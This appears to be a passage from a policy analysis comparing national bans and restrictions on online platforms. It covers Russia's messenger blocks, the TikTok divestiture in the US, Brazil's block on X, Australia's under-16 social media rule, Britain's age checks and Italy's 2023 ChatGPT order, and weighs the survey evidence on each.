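One set of figures contradicts this. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that Telegram's monthly audience grew by 26% in the year to September, to 114 million. That is hard to believe, because it would be more than three-quarters of Russia's population, apparently on Android phones alone. A count of devices could exceed the number of people, since some Russians now carry a second phone to keep Max away from their private messages. CNews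 also reports that WhatsApp's audience fell by 30% over the same year, though small rises in July and August suggest the decline has levelled off.

The share of Russians who get news from Telegram channels also fell, from 28% in February to 13% in July, according to the Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). By July, channels on Max had reached 13%. If the Kremlin wanted to move people from independent channels to ones it can control more easily, it has had some success, though reported news use doesn't measure what people believe.

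BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Instagram and Discord, which Russia also blocks, reached more people while Telegram and WhatsApp lost users. This may partly reflect a gateway effect, in which people who got a VPN to reach Telegram found that they could also use Instagram. But others may have moved their conversations from Telegram or WhatsApp to Discord, and audience totals can't distinguish the two explanations. Some users have also moved in directions the government did not plan. In July, CNews reported that interest in messengers little known in Russia had grown by a quarter in three months.

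#### Costs to the government

In August, 63% of Russians said they had recently had trouble with messaging apps, and 20% said it had made their lives seriously harder, according to the Levada Center. The first figure had fallen 11 percentage points since March, perhaps because people had adapted or because the disruption had eased.

A state pollster found that President Vladimir Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, then recovered slightly. The Straits Times lists rising prices, higher taxes and war fatigue as other likely causes, so it is unclear how much of the fall the restrictions caused. Moscow also lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March, which probably annoyed people more than the loss of any single app.

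Some people were clearly opposed to the restrictions themselves. InternetUA, summarising an analysis by Mikhail Komin of the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports unauthorised protests across Russia over the Telegram block, as well as objections from within the political elite. The authorities searched and arrested organisers, but also postponed a charge on "foreign" internet traffic that would have made VPNs more expensive. In April Putin told lawmakers that focusing only on bans was "counterproductive". Officials justify the controls by the war in Ukraine, yet people still objected, so an outside threat does not guarantee acceptance. Russians were losing their main ways of talking to family and colleagues, whereas Ukraine had blocked a network based in the country it was fighting.

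The concessions did not last long. The three-year budget now includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, Meduza reports, and the digital ministry again wants VPN users to pay much more for mobile internet. Using a VPN was still legal as of June, but investigators had begun in October to cite having one as a reason to hold suspects in custody, according to CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026). If that becomes common, fear of punishment may deter people who have kept using VPNs despite slow connections.

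## Bans used to make a company comply: TikTok in the United States, X in Brazil

The United States and Brazil used bans mainly to make a company change, whereas China, Ukraine and Russia blocked foreign networks to stop people using them. A 2024 US law threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. In Brazil, a judge blocked X until it obeyed court orders. Such a ban can succeed without any user losing the service if the company believes the threat and complies.

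### The 2024 law and the Supreme Court

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to complete a "qualified divestiture". If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies could no longer serve TikTok in the United States, although users would not be breaking the law. A qualifying sale had to end any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owner, as Senator Edward Markey pointed out in a letter to TikTok's US business (Markey (2026)).

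The government gave two reasons for the law: Chinese data collection and covert manipulation of content. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that TikTok's chief executive testified in 2023 that ByteDance held at least seven years of US users' data in China. Markey's letter gives examples of content manipulation, such as promoting false information about elections or removing posts critical of China.

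TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated their right to free speech. A federal appeals court disagreed and accepted both of the government's reasons for the law (Middle Tennessee State University's *TikTok v. Garland*). The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled unanimously against TikTok a week later (SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*).

The justices acknowledged that more than 170 million Americans used TikTok to express themselves and find a community. But they held that Congress's "well-supported" concerns about data collection justified singling out one app, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) reports. Because the ruling rested on data collection, it left open whether the fear of covert influence alone would have been enough to uphold the law.

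### A night offline and a year of extensions

TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement of the ban once he returned to office on the 20th. The law firm Wiggin and Dana remarked in *Supreme Court Update* (2025) that the app was back before many users had missed it.

App stores were more cautious. They kept TikTok off for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, an article in the University of Miami's law review. For most of that time, Apple and Google were holding out even though Trump had signed the first delay on 20 January. The law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. The two companies restored the app only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalised.

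Trump then kept moving the deadline:

| Order signed | Enforcement delayed until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. According to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West*, the first order alone delayed the ban for 75 days, on the grounds that the law interfered with the president's responsibility for national security. Markey calls the repeated delays illegal.

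ByteDance seems to have had little reason to take each new deadline seriously, because Trump had campaigned on saving TikTok and credited it with helping him reach younger voters. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that the app mattered much more to Trump than to China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that this strengthened China's position in the talks. It also notes that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the opposite account, saying that the threat of letting TikTok go dark finally secured the deal. Bessent had helped negotiate the deal and had an obvious reason to say this, so its terms are better evidence of how strong the threat was than his account.

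### What ByteDance gave up

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last deadline, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). It moved TikTok's US operations to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The cloud-computing company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX manage it and own 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans*. Other investors hold the remaining 35% or so. Most of the directors are American.

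ByteDance also kept the recommendation algorithm, which decides what each user sees, and licenses a copy to the new company. Axios' *Inside Trump's deal to save TikTok* (2025) explains that selling the algorithm would have prevented ByteDance from running TikTok in other countries. Companies on ByteDance's side still handle advertising and online shopping in the United States, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*.

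Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the deal looks a lot like Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Under that plan, Oracle would have stored Americans' data and checked TikTok's code. The main difference is who owns the company. If Gordon is right, the law achieved a change of ownership that ByteDance had resisted, but otherwise the government got roughly what it could have had without a ban.

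#### Whether the harms fell

The deal probably does more to protect data than to limit influence. Oracle's cloud now holds US users' data, and an American-controlled company decides who can see it. That should make it harder for the Chinese authorities to obtain new data, but it can't retrieve any data already copied to China. However, Space Daily quotes Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that the deal had improved nobody's privacy.

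To prevent covert influence, the new company is supposed to review the algorithm's source code and retrain the algorithm on US users' data. Markey raises several problems with this plan in his letter. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years. Even a complete review might miss a small change that made one kind of video slightly more common, because ordinary commercial adjustments look much the same. Reviewers would also have to check urgent security fixes from ByteDance quickly, and someone could hide a malicious change in one. The company had also not said how much of the system it would retrain, or when.

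Markey opposed the law from the start and wanted TikTok to stay online, so he didn't write the letter because he had hoped for a ban. The Trump administration responds that the new company controls the algorithm, the code and content moderation, and that trusted American security partners will monitor the retraining. Legis1, a political news service, reports this response in its summary of the Congressional Research Service's analysis.

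Both harms were largely risks of what China's government might do later, so counting incidents could not show whether the risks had fallen. Outsiders have to judge the safeguards instead, and they have had little information to judge them by. Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported in July that ByteDance had disclosed few details of the deal. The security officer, Will Farrell, was due to testify before a House committee in September, but the company pulled out. TikTok representatives are now expected at a public round table on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information: TikTok вызвали в Конгресс* (2026).

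The administration already treats the matter as settled. In July 2026 the Justice Department lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, though agencies can still decide against the app, as Twin Cities News Talk's *TikTok Permitted On Federal Devices After Ownership Change* (2026) reports.

### Why support for a ban fell

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has tracked opinion on a TikTok ban since 2023. Its 2025 questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) asked, "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?", and people could also answer that they were not sure. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* and EMARKETER's *Support for US TikTok ban wanes as app plays key role*.

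| Survey | Adults who supported a ban | Stage the ban had reached |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | Congress was questioning TikTok's chief executive |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | No law yet |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | Law passed, with the deadline about six months away |
| March 2025 | 34% | Deadline passed, enforcement delayed |

Opposition rose from 22% to 32% between the first and last surveys, and 33% were unsure in 2025, according to WSB-TV.

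The timing of the decline doesn't fit very well with reactance, in which Americans would have turned against the ban as they came closer to losing the app. Support had fallen by 12 of the 16 points by autumn 2023, before Congress passed anything, and it was slightly higher after the shutdown than in the summer before it. Support may have been at a peak during the first survey, since it took place in the same month as a heated and widely reported hearing.

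The growth of TikTok's audience explains some of the fall in support for a ban. In 2025, 12% of users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users, according to Net Influencer's *Support for TikTok Ban Down 16 Percent in Two Years*. *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use TikTok has risen from 21% in 2021 to 37%. At the 2025 rates, overall support would have been about 38% with the smaller audience (0.21 × 12 + 0.79 × 45) and about 33% with the larger one. Audience growth explains at most those five points of the fall, because some of the new users had joined before the first survey.

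Most of the change must therefore have another cause. The share of people who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59% to 49%. Opponents told Pew that a ban would threaten free speech and that there wasn't enough evidence against the app. People may have found the security argument less convincing after two years of warnings without a public example of Chinese interference.

Trump's change of mind probably contributed less to the decline in support for a ban than it might seem. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 and came out against a ban only in March 2024, after most of the decline. Support also fell in both parties, and by 2025 it stood at 39% among Republicans and 30% among Democrats. Democratic support had risen slightly since the previous summer, perhaps because Trump was now defending TikTok.

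These surveys don't measure legitimacy, since someone can dislike the TikTok law and still accept that Congress had the right to pass it.

### The move to RedNote

In the week before the deadline, some American users moved to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network known in English as RedNote, and called themselves "TikTok refugees". Reuters reported that more than 700,000 people had joined in two days. Even if all of them were American TikTok users, they would make up about 0.4% of TikTok's 170 million users in the United States.

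Many of the newcomers introduced themselves with pictures of their cats. Conversations with Chinese users soon moved on to living costs and what each country's media said about the other, according to *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025). People also argued about the ban and free speech.

Choosing another Chinese app was at least partly an act of defiance, which makes this a small case of backlash. It was also an awkward form of displacement, because Congress had feared that China might collect Americans' data and shape what they saw, and these users had moved to a network that operates under Chinese censorship. RedNote filtered some political hashtags. *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) quotes a user who warned on 13 January that much of what people post on TikTok isn't allowed in China, and concludes that the app could only be a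 "short-term shelter".

TikTok's return on 19 January removed the main reason to stay on RedNote. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) finds that moves driven by politics tend to be unstable, because established habits pull people back to the platform they left. Creators who moved to RedNote had given up their followers and were meeting strangers through shared hashtags, so they had a lot to go back to. Some stayed, but it is unclear how many. If the ban had lasted for months, the result might have been very different, and more Americans would probably have gone to Instagram or YouTube than to RedNote.

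### X in Brazil

Brazil's dispute with X began when Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice leading investigations into attacks on Brazil's democracy, ordered X to block accounts accused of spreading disinformation. X's owner, Elon Musk, called this censorship, and in August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office. This left X without the legal representative that Brazilian law requires. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to appoint one. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the service. A panel of five justices unanimously backed the order three days later.

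The order also set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000), roughly three years' pay at Brazil's minimum wage, for anyone who reached X through a VPN. The fine makes circumvention hard to measure, because people who got round the block had good reason to hide it. Moraes initially wanted Apple and Google to remove VPN apps too, but dropped that demand within hours. The American law penalized only companies, and Ukraine let people keep using VKontakte through VPNs.

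Many users went to Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X. It gained millions of users in Brazil within days, according to a CNBC report cited in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) seems to show a much smaller effect. Of the moves from X to Bluesky that it tracked, it linked 153 (0.31%) to Brazil's block and 6,077 (12.21%) to nine days in November 2024, around the US presidential election. But the Brazil figure covers only 31 August, and the study's users weren't chosen to represent Brazil. The November moves show that people also leave a platform in large numbers when nobody has blocked it.

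#### How X came back

The court froze Brazilian bank accounts belonging to X and Starlink, which another of Musk's companies runs, and took money from both to cover X's unpaid fines. When a change to X's servers briefly restored access for many Brazilians in September, Moraes set a further fine of 5 million reais for each day the access continued.

X then complied by naming a legal representative, blocking the accounts and paying about $5 million in fines. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, just over five weeks after it began. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) cites news reports on the missing representative and the final payment.

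Brazil's ban clearly succeeded in making X comply, but its demands were also much easier to meet than America's. X could appoint a lawyer and pay a fine in a few days, and the court could check that it had done so. ByteDance had to break up a business and prove that it kept no hidden influence. Some governments have since blocked X's chatbot, Grok, in the same way and lifted their blocks after the company made promises.

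It is less clear whether the block reduced disinformation. The people behind the blocked accounts could post on other networks, where their followers could find them. A count of posts on X alone would not include what they posted elsewhere.

The court probably lost legitimacy among people who already distrusted it. On 7 September supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom Moraes was investigating, held a large rally in São Paulo and demanded Moraes's impeachment. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended the block. The rally showed how strongly one side felt, but many protesters had wanted Moraes removed long before X went offline. Taking money from Starlink, a separate company, also gave critics a reasonable complaint about due process.

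### India's TikTok ban

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the disputed border. The government said the apps threatened India's sovereignty and security. It made the ban permanent in January 2021, and the ban stayed in force.

India banned TikTok even though the app had about 200 million users there, more than it has in the United States, so a large audience alone does not protect an app. The politics differed from those in the United States. The deaths had made Chinese products unpopular, and a ban let India respond to China without further fighting. No leading politician had built a campaign on TikTok or promised to save it, and the government that decided on the ban was also responsible for carrying it out.

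India wasn't asking ByteDance to sell anything, either, so it had no negotiations to delay the ban for. When a government threatens a ban to force a sale, both sides have a reason to keep talking, and each round of talks is a reason to postpone the ban. As with Nepal's TikTok ban, people could still use WhatsApp to reach their families, and Instagram and YouTube both launched short-video features in India within three months. The creators who had earned money or built a following on TikTok lost the most, but they were a small part of its audience.

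### A law that survived in court and went unenforced

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law, but the government chose not to enforce it for the next year. The obstacle was the president rather than the courts, where restrictions are usually expected to fail. Congress had written a deadline into the law but left enforcement to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Besides postponing action, the department told technology companies in letters that it was giving up any claim against them for keeping TikTok available in the meantime.

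Few people were in a position to challenge the delay in court. The companies that could have faced fines were glad of it, and so were TikTok's users. Individual members of Congress could complain, but they usually can't sue a president for failing to enforce a law. The law also gave the president the final decision on whether a sale counted as a qualified divestiture. Markey argues that Trump used this power to approve the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had tried to prohibit.

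In Brazil, the judge who ordered X blocked could also fine the company and decide when it had complied, so X could not wait for a friendlier official. This made Brazil's threat more believable than America's, but it gave one person a great deal of power. India's ban has lasted longest, under a government that wanted it and had nothing to gain by lifting it.

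## Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule puts pressure on companies, as the American law on TikTok and Brazil's order against X did, but adults can keep using the services. eSafety, the national online safety regulator, believes the rule covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty.

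Most teenagers below the age limit still seem to be on social media. Parents' support for the rule hardly changed in its first three months.

### Why the duty falls on companies

A 14-year-old in Australia who opens a TikTok account breaks no law, so the police never have to confront a child over it, and parents can't be fined for allowing it. In Brazil, by contrast, ordinary users risked a heavy fine for getting round the block on X.

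The rule also avoids much of what made Nepal's ban so unpopular. It exempts messaging services such as WhatsApp, so children can still talk to relatives abroad. The people who lose the most are too young to vote, and companies have more reason to fight the rule than families do.

Neither children nor social media companies have much reason to make the rule work. Children want to keep their accounts, and a company that enforces the age limit strictly loses users. Enforcement therefore depends on the regulator, eSafety, which has a hard case to prove. To win a penalty, it has to establish what steps a company could have taken, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones the company took. It also can't rule that a platform is covered, so if a company disagrees, a court decides.

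### What changed in the first three months

eSafety is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which helped design it and reviewed the first report. In November and December 2025, researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. They surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026. The results below cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

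| | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Social media users whose parent did not know they used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |
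| Parents who supported the rule | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Much of the gap is due to YouTube, which anyone can watch without an account. Nearly three-quarters of the children still used YouTube, compared with about a third who used TikTok.

The survey followed the same children, so it also shows how their use changed. Out of every 100 children, about 13 had an account before the rule and none afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account, and only three had stopped altogether. Another five gained an account.

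Losing an account may still protect a child who keeps watching videos. Without an account, a child can't post or receive private messages, and the platform has less information to base recommendations on. The three-month survey covered problems such as losing sleep to be online, but contact with strangers and most other online harms were left for a later round.

An earlier survey, described in eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), gave a more encouraging result. Among 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% before the rule to 31.3% after it. The children's own answers are probably more reliable, since many parents don't know what their children use. Some of the parents were also answering about younger children, and they had to remember whether their child had an account before the rule.

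### Why removing 4.7 million accounts left most teenagers online

In January 2026, eSafety reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. Australia has about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the figure can't be a count of children.

Many children have accounts on several platforms, and sometimes more than one on the same platform. A girl who loses two TikTok accounts and one Snapchat account adds three to the total of 4.7 million, but she still counts as an account holder if she keeps her Instagram account. Some of the 4.7 million accounts had been idle. Some companies use a single account for several products and had to block one of those products, so the total also includes accounts of children who had never tried to use the blocked product.

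Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a small study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost a social media account and 105 had kept or created at least one. At least 26 had therefore done both.

Later removal figures are just as hard to interpret. Meta (2026) said it had removed more than 750,000 under-16 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June. By early December its total was 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). This rough doubling suggests that Meta was looking harder, but the total may also count the same child more than once if they opened new accounts after Meta closed their old ones.

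#### How children kept their accounts

Few of the children needed any technical skill. Of the 357 who still had an account at three months, 50.2% said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason, which 37.1% gave, was that their account listed an age of 16 or over. Some of them may have entered a false age years earlier, since most platforms already had a minimum age of 13. In 18.2% of cases an age check had got the child's age wrong. (Children could give more than one reason.)

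Deliberate circumvention was less common. About 11% said a parent had helped them get round the restriction, and 7.4% said they had used a VPN. The VPN users made up roughly 3% of all the children surveyed.

These figures leave out children who borrow an account, because only those with their own account were asked. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 covered borrowed accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that between 9% and 29% had reached platforms through someone else's account, and 15–19% had used a fake one. About two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check, though often the platform had only asked them to state their age. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

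eSafety blames the companies for most of the failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, because it is also building a legal case against them. The companies have an interest too, and have urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026). Still, if half the children who kept accounts say that a platform never asked their age, it is hard to put most of the blame on clever teenagers.

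### What changed at home

The rise in parents who didn't know about their child's social media use is the most worrying side effect. The rise was significant among parents of girls (from 20.2% to 33.2%) and of children aged 10 to 12 (from 35.4% to 49.1%). Children may have begun to hide what they were doing, or parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with it. Either way, a child who meets a bully or a predator online may find it harder to ask for help. Alternatively, parents may have been unusually attentive during the first survey, when the coming rule was in the news.

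There were also signs of displacement. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming became slightly more frequent. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety didn't consider restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Some children had evidently added new services without giving up old ones, since they used social media about as often as before.

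The change in what children believed about one another could matter more in the long run. Many parents would rather keep a 12-year-old off social media but don't want their child to be the only one left out. If enough families think that others are waiting too, refusing to allow it becomes easier. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. One parent of a younger child told the researchers that the government's support gave "extra justification" to a rule the family already had.

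But beliefs changed much more than behaviour did, and they could change back. Another family's 14-year-old left Snapchat when the law changed, enjoyed the break, and then returned because the rest of the group was still there. A teenager who had lost Instagram complained, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out". If the rule mainly affects those who follow it, the young people it is meant to protect could stop seeing it as legitimate.

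The evaluation did not ask children whether they supported the rule, so its legitimacy with them now is unknown. Before the rule started, 43.8% expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 19.9% said it had, and 65.4% reported no effect. This resembles the pattern Granulo and colleagues found, in which people object less once a measure is in place, but a simpler explanation is that most of the children had kept what they were afraid of losing.

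About two-thirds of parents supported the rule both times, and a little over 20% opposed it. This evidence has the same weakness, because few of these families had yet had to deal with a teenager cut off from every account.

### Why the evaluation can't yet settle the effect on wellbeing

Children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing were about the same after three months. This does not show that the rule has no effect on mental health.

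So few children stopped using social media that even a large benefit to them would barely raise the average. Suppose that giving it up improves a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely children's scores vary). If 3% of children give it up, the average rises by 0.03 × 0.3, or 0.009 standard deviations. The smallest significant change in any average score in the evaluation was 0.09, ten times as large. Even if all 13% who lost their accounts got the full benefit, the average would rise by only about 0.04.

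The evaluation also has no control group, because the rule applied to every under-16 in Australia on the same day. The first survey ran from the end of the school year into the summer holidays, and the second was a few months into the next year. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, which eSafety attributes to the time of year. Mood could also vary with the time of year, and the children were several months older. Ordinary seasonal changes could therefore hide a real improvement or a real decline.

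The Newcastle study allows a rough comparison because it included teenagers too old for the rule. Daily social media use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. If use in the younger group would otherwise have risen as it did in the older one, the rule reduced it by more than the small observed fall. That is a big assumption, since 16-year-olds are gaining independence in other ways.

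By contrast, the study of 136 teenagers found that their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. This result is more recent but is a weaker test of the rule, because the surveys were nearly two and a half years apart and social media habits could have changed before the rule began.

eSafety planned to survey families again in June and July 2026, but the six-month results do not seem to be public yet. It also plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That will help, though the two groups may differ from the start, because a child who gave a true date of birth was easier to find. Phone tracking, for families who agree to it, and school and health records should be more reliable than children's memories of how long they spent online, as eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* describes. A government review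 of the law is due to begin in 2027.

### Fines, lawsuits and a constitutional challenge

In March 2026, eSafety announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It had found that some platforms invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, and some let them repeat the same check until they passed. Parents often had trouble reporting an underage account.

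The regulator hoped to decide some of these cases by the middle of the year. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the government would sue, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). The five platforms belong to four companies. Hutchinson (2026) also describes the companies' alleged failures in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*.

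In June the government also announced a bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Internal emails could be especially useful for showing what a company knew about its younger users and what it chose not to do. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

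Reddit and a libertarian advocacy group have asked the High Court to strike the law down. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but its courts protect communication about politics. At a hearing in November, Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government answered that the law was a modest step to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026). There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

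### Britain's age checks and the debate over VPNs

If Australian platforms start checking ages properly, more children may look for ways around the checks. Britain gives some indication of what could happen. Since 25 July 2025, its Online Safety Act has required websites that show pornography and some other harmful material to check users' ages. Adults have to prove their age too, so the British checks have affected far more people than the Australian rule has so far.

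Proton VPN reported that sign-ups in Britain rose by more than 1,400% within hours. As in Nepal, the percentage alone doesn't show how many people were involved. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before the checks, over 1.4 million at the peak in mid-August, and around 900,000 in November. Daily use roughly doubled, then lost about two-thirds of that increase.

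These totals don't show how many of the new users were children. Many adults also had a reason to get a VPN, because they didn't want to show identification to a pornography site. Ofcom also reported that visits to such sites fell by almost a third in the first three months, but that count would miss visitors using VPNs, so the true fall was probably smaller.

A VPN is also more useful against Britain's checks than Australia's, because a visitor to a website can avoid a British check just by appearing to be in a country without one. An Australian teenager's existing account has a history, friends and often a phone number, which may reveal where its owner lives even if the teenager uses a VPN. Stricter enforcement in Australia might therefore lead more teenagers to borrow accounts or lie about their age than to use VPNs.

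The British checks did cause some backlash. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and the government refused. The increase in VPN use then led to calls for further restrictions. In August 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called VPNs a loophole that the government should close for children. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop companies from providing VPNs to under-18s, against the wishes of the government, which preferred to consult the public first.

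Other democracies have tried to restrict VPNs and then backed down. In December 2025, Denmark's government dropped a plan to ban using VPNs to reach blocked websites or foreign streaming services. Lawmakers in the US state of Wisconsin removed a clause from an age-check bill that would have required pornography sites to block VPN users.

An age limit for VPNs would be hard to confine to children. Businesses use VPNs to protect remote workers, and providers would have to check the age of every customer, including people who bought a VPN to avoid identifying themselves. Reputable providers would probably comply, which could push teenagers toward free services that collect and sell their data. The gain in Australia would be small, because only about 3% of the surveyed children said a VPN had helped them keep an account.

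### The case for and against the rule

The Australian government compares the rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers still drink, but few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. A legal age gives parents a rule to cite and changes what seems normal, and the surveys found early signs of both. The main failure also looks fixable, because platforms can ask more users for proof of age without anyone punishing a child, and larger fines would give platforms a reason to do so.

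One weakness in the comparison is that a shop assistant who doubts a customer's age asks for identification, while half the children who kept accounts said that a platform had not asked. Better checks would mean collecting more images of faces or identity documents, including from adults, which could make the rule less popular.

Opponents can also point out that the law's drawbacks have appeared before its benefits. Some children have lost touch with friends, and more parents do not know what their children do online. A 13-year-old who stays on a platform by claiming to be an adult may also miss its protections for teenagers. A large fall in harm might justify these drawbacks, but no study has yet found one.

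So far, the evidence supports giving the rule more time but not much credit. It has avoided serious public backlash partly because its target was sensible and partly because most families have barely felt its effects. If the lawsuits and fines succeed, more teenagers will lose their accounts, and the surveys due in late 2026 and 2027 will be a much better test of the rule's effect on their wellbeing and of their parents' support for it.

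## Bans and withdrawals of AI models

Australia's age limit did not restrict adults, but bans on AI chatbots have usually applied to everyone in a country. Most of the well-documented bans were short. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for between five days and three weeks in early 2026. Each time, access returned after the company made or promised changes, much as happened with X in Brazil. Companies also withdraw models on their own initiative, which can anger users as much as a government ban.

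### Italy and ChatGPT, spring 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a fault had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, give its four grounds:

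- OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but nothing checked users' ages.

OpenAI itself cut off Italian users on 31 March, since it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. The Garante had not told internet providers to block anything. Its order came without warning, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

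Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, lists the regulator's terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear privacy notice, ask Italian users their age and find a different legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. It had until September to introduce a proper age-verification system.

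ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with more information about how it used data and new rights to opt out, as DW reported. OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

#### What the ban achieved

The ban made OpenAI act quickly. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the company would not have made these changes voluntarily. But the changes were modest. The conditions did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain a model it had already trained on personal data. The immediate age check relied on users to state their own age, which has also let many Australian teenagers keep their accounts. The right to correct false statements is little use to people who don't know that ChatGPT is making them.

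The regulator also fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The changes that the ban produced have outlasted the fine, but no court has settled whether the regulator was right about the law.

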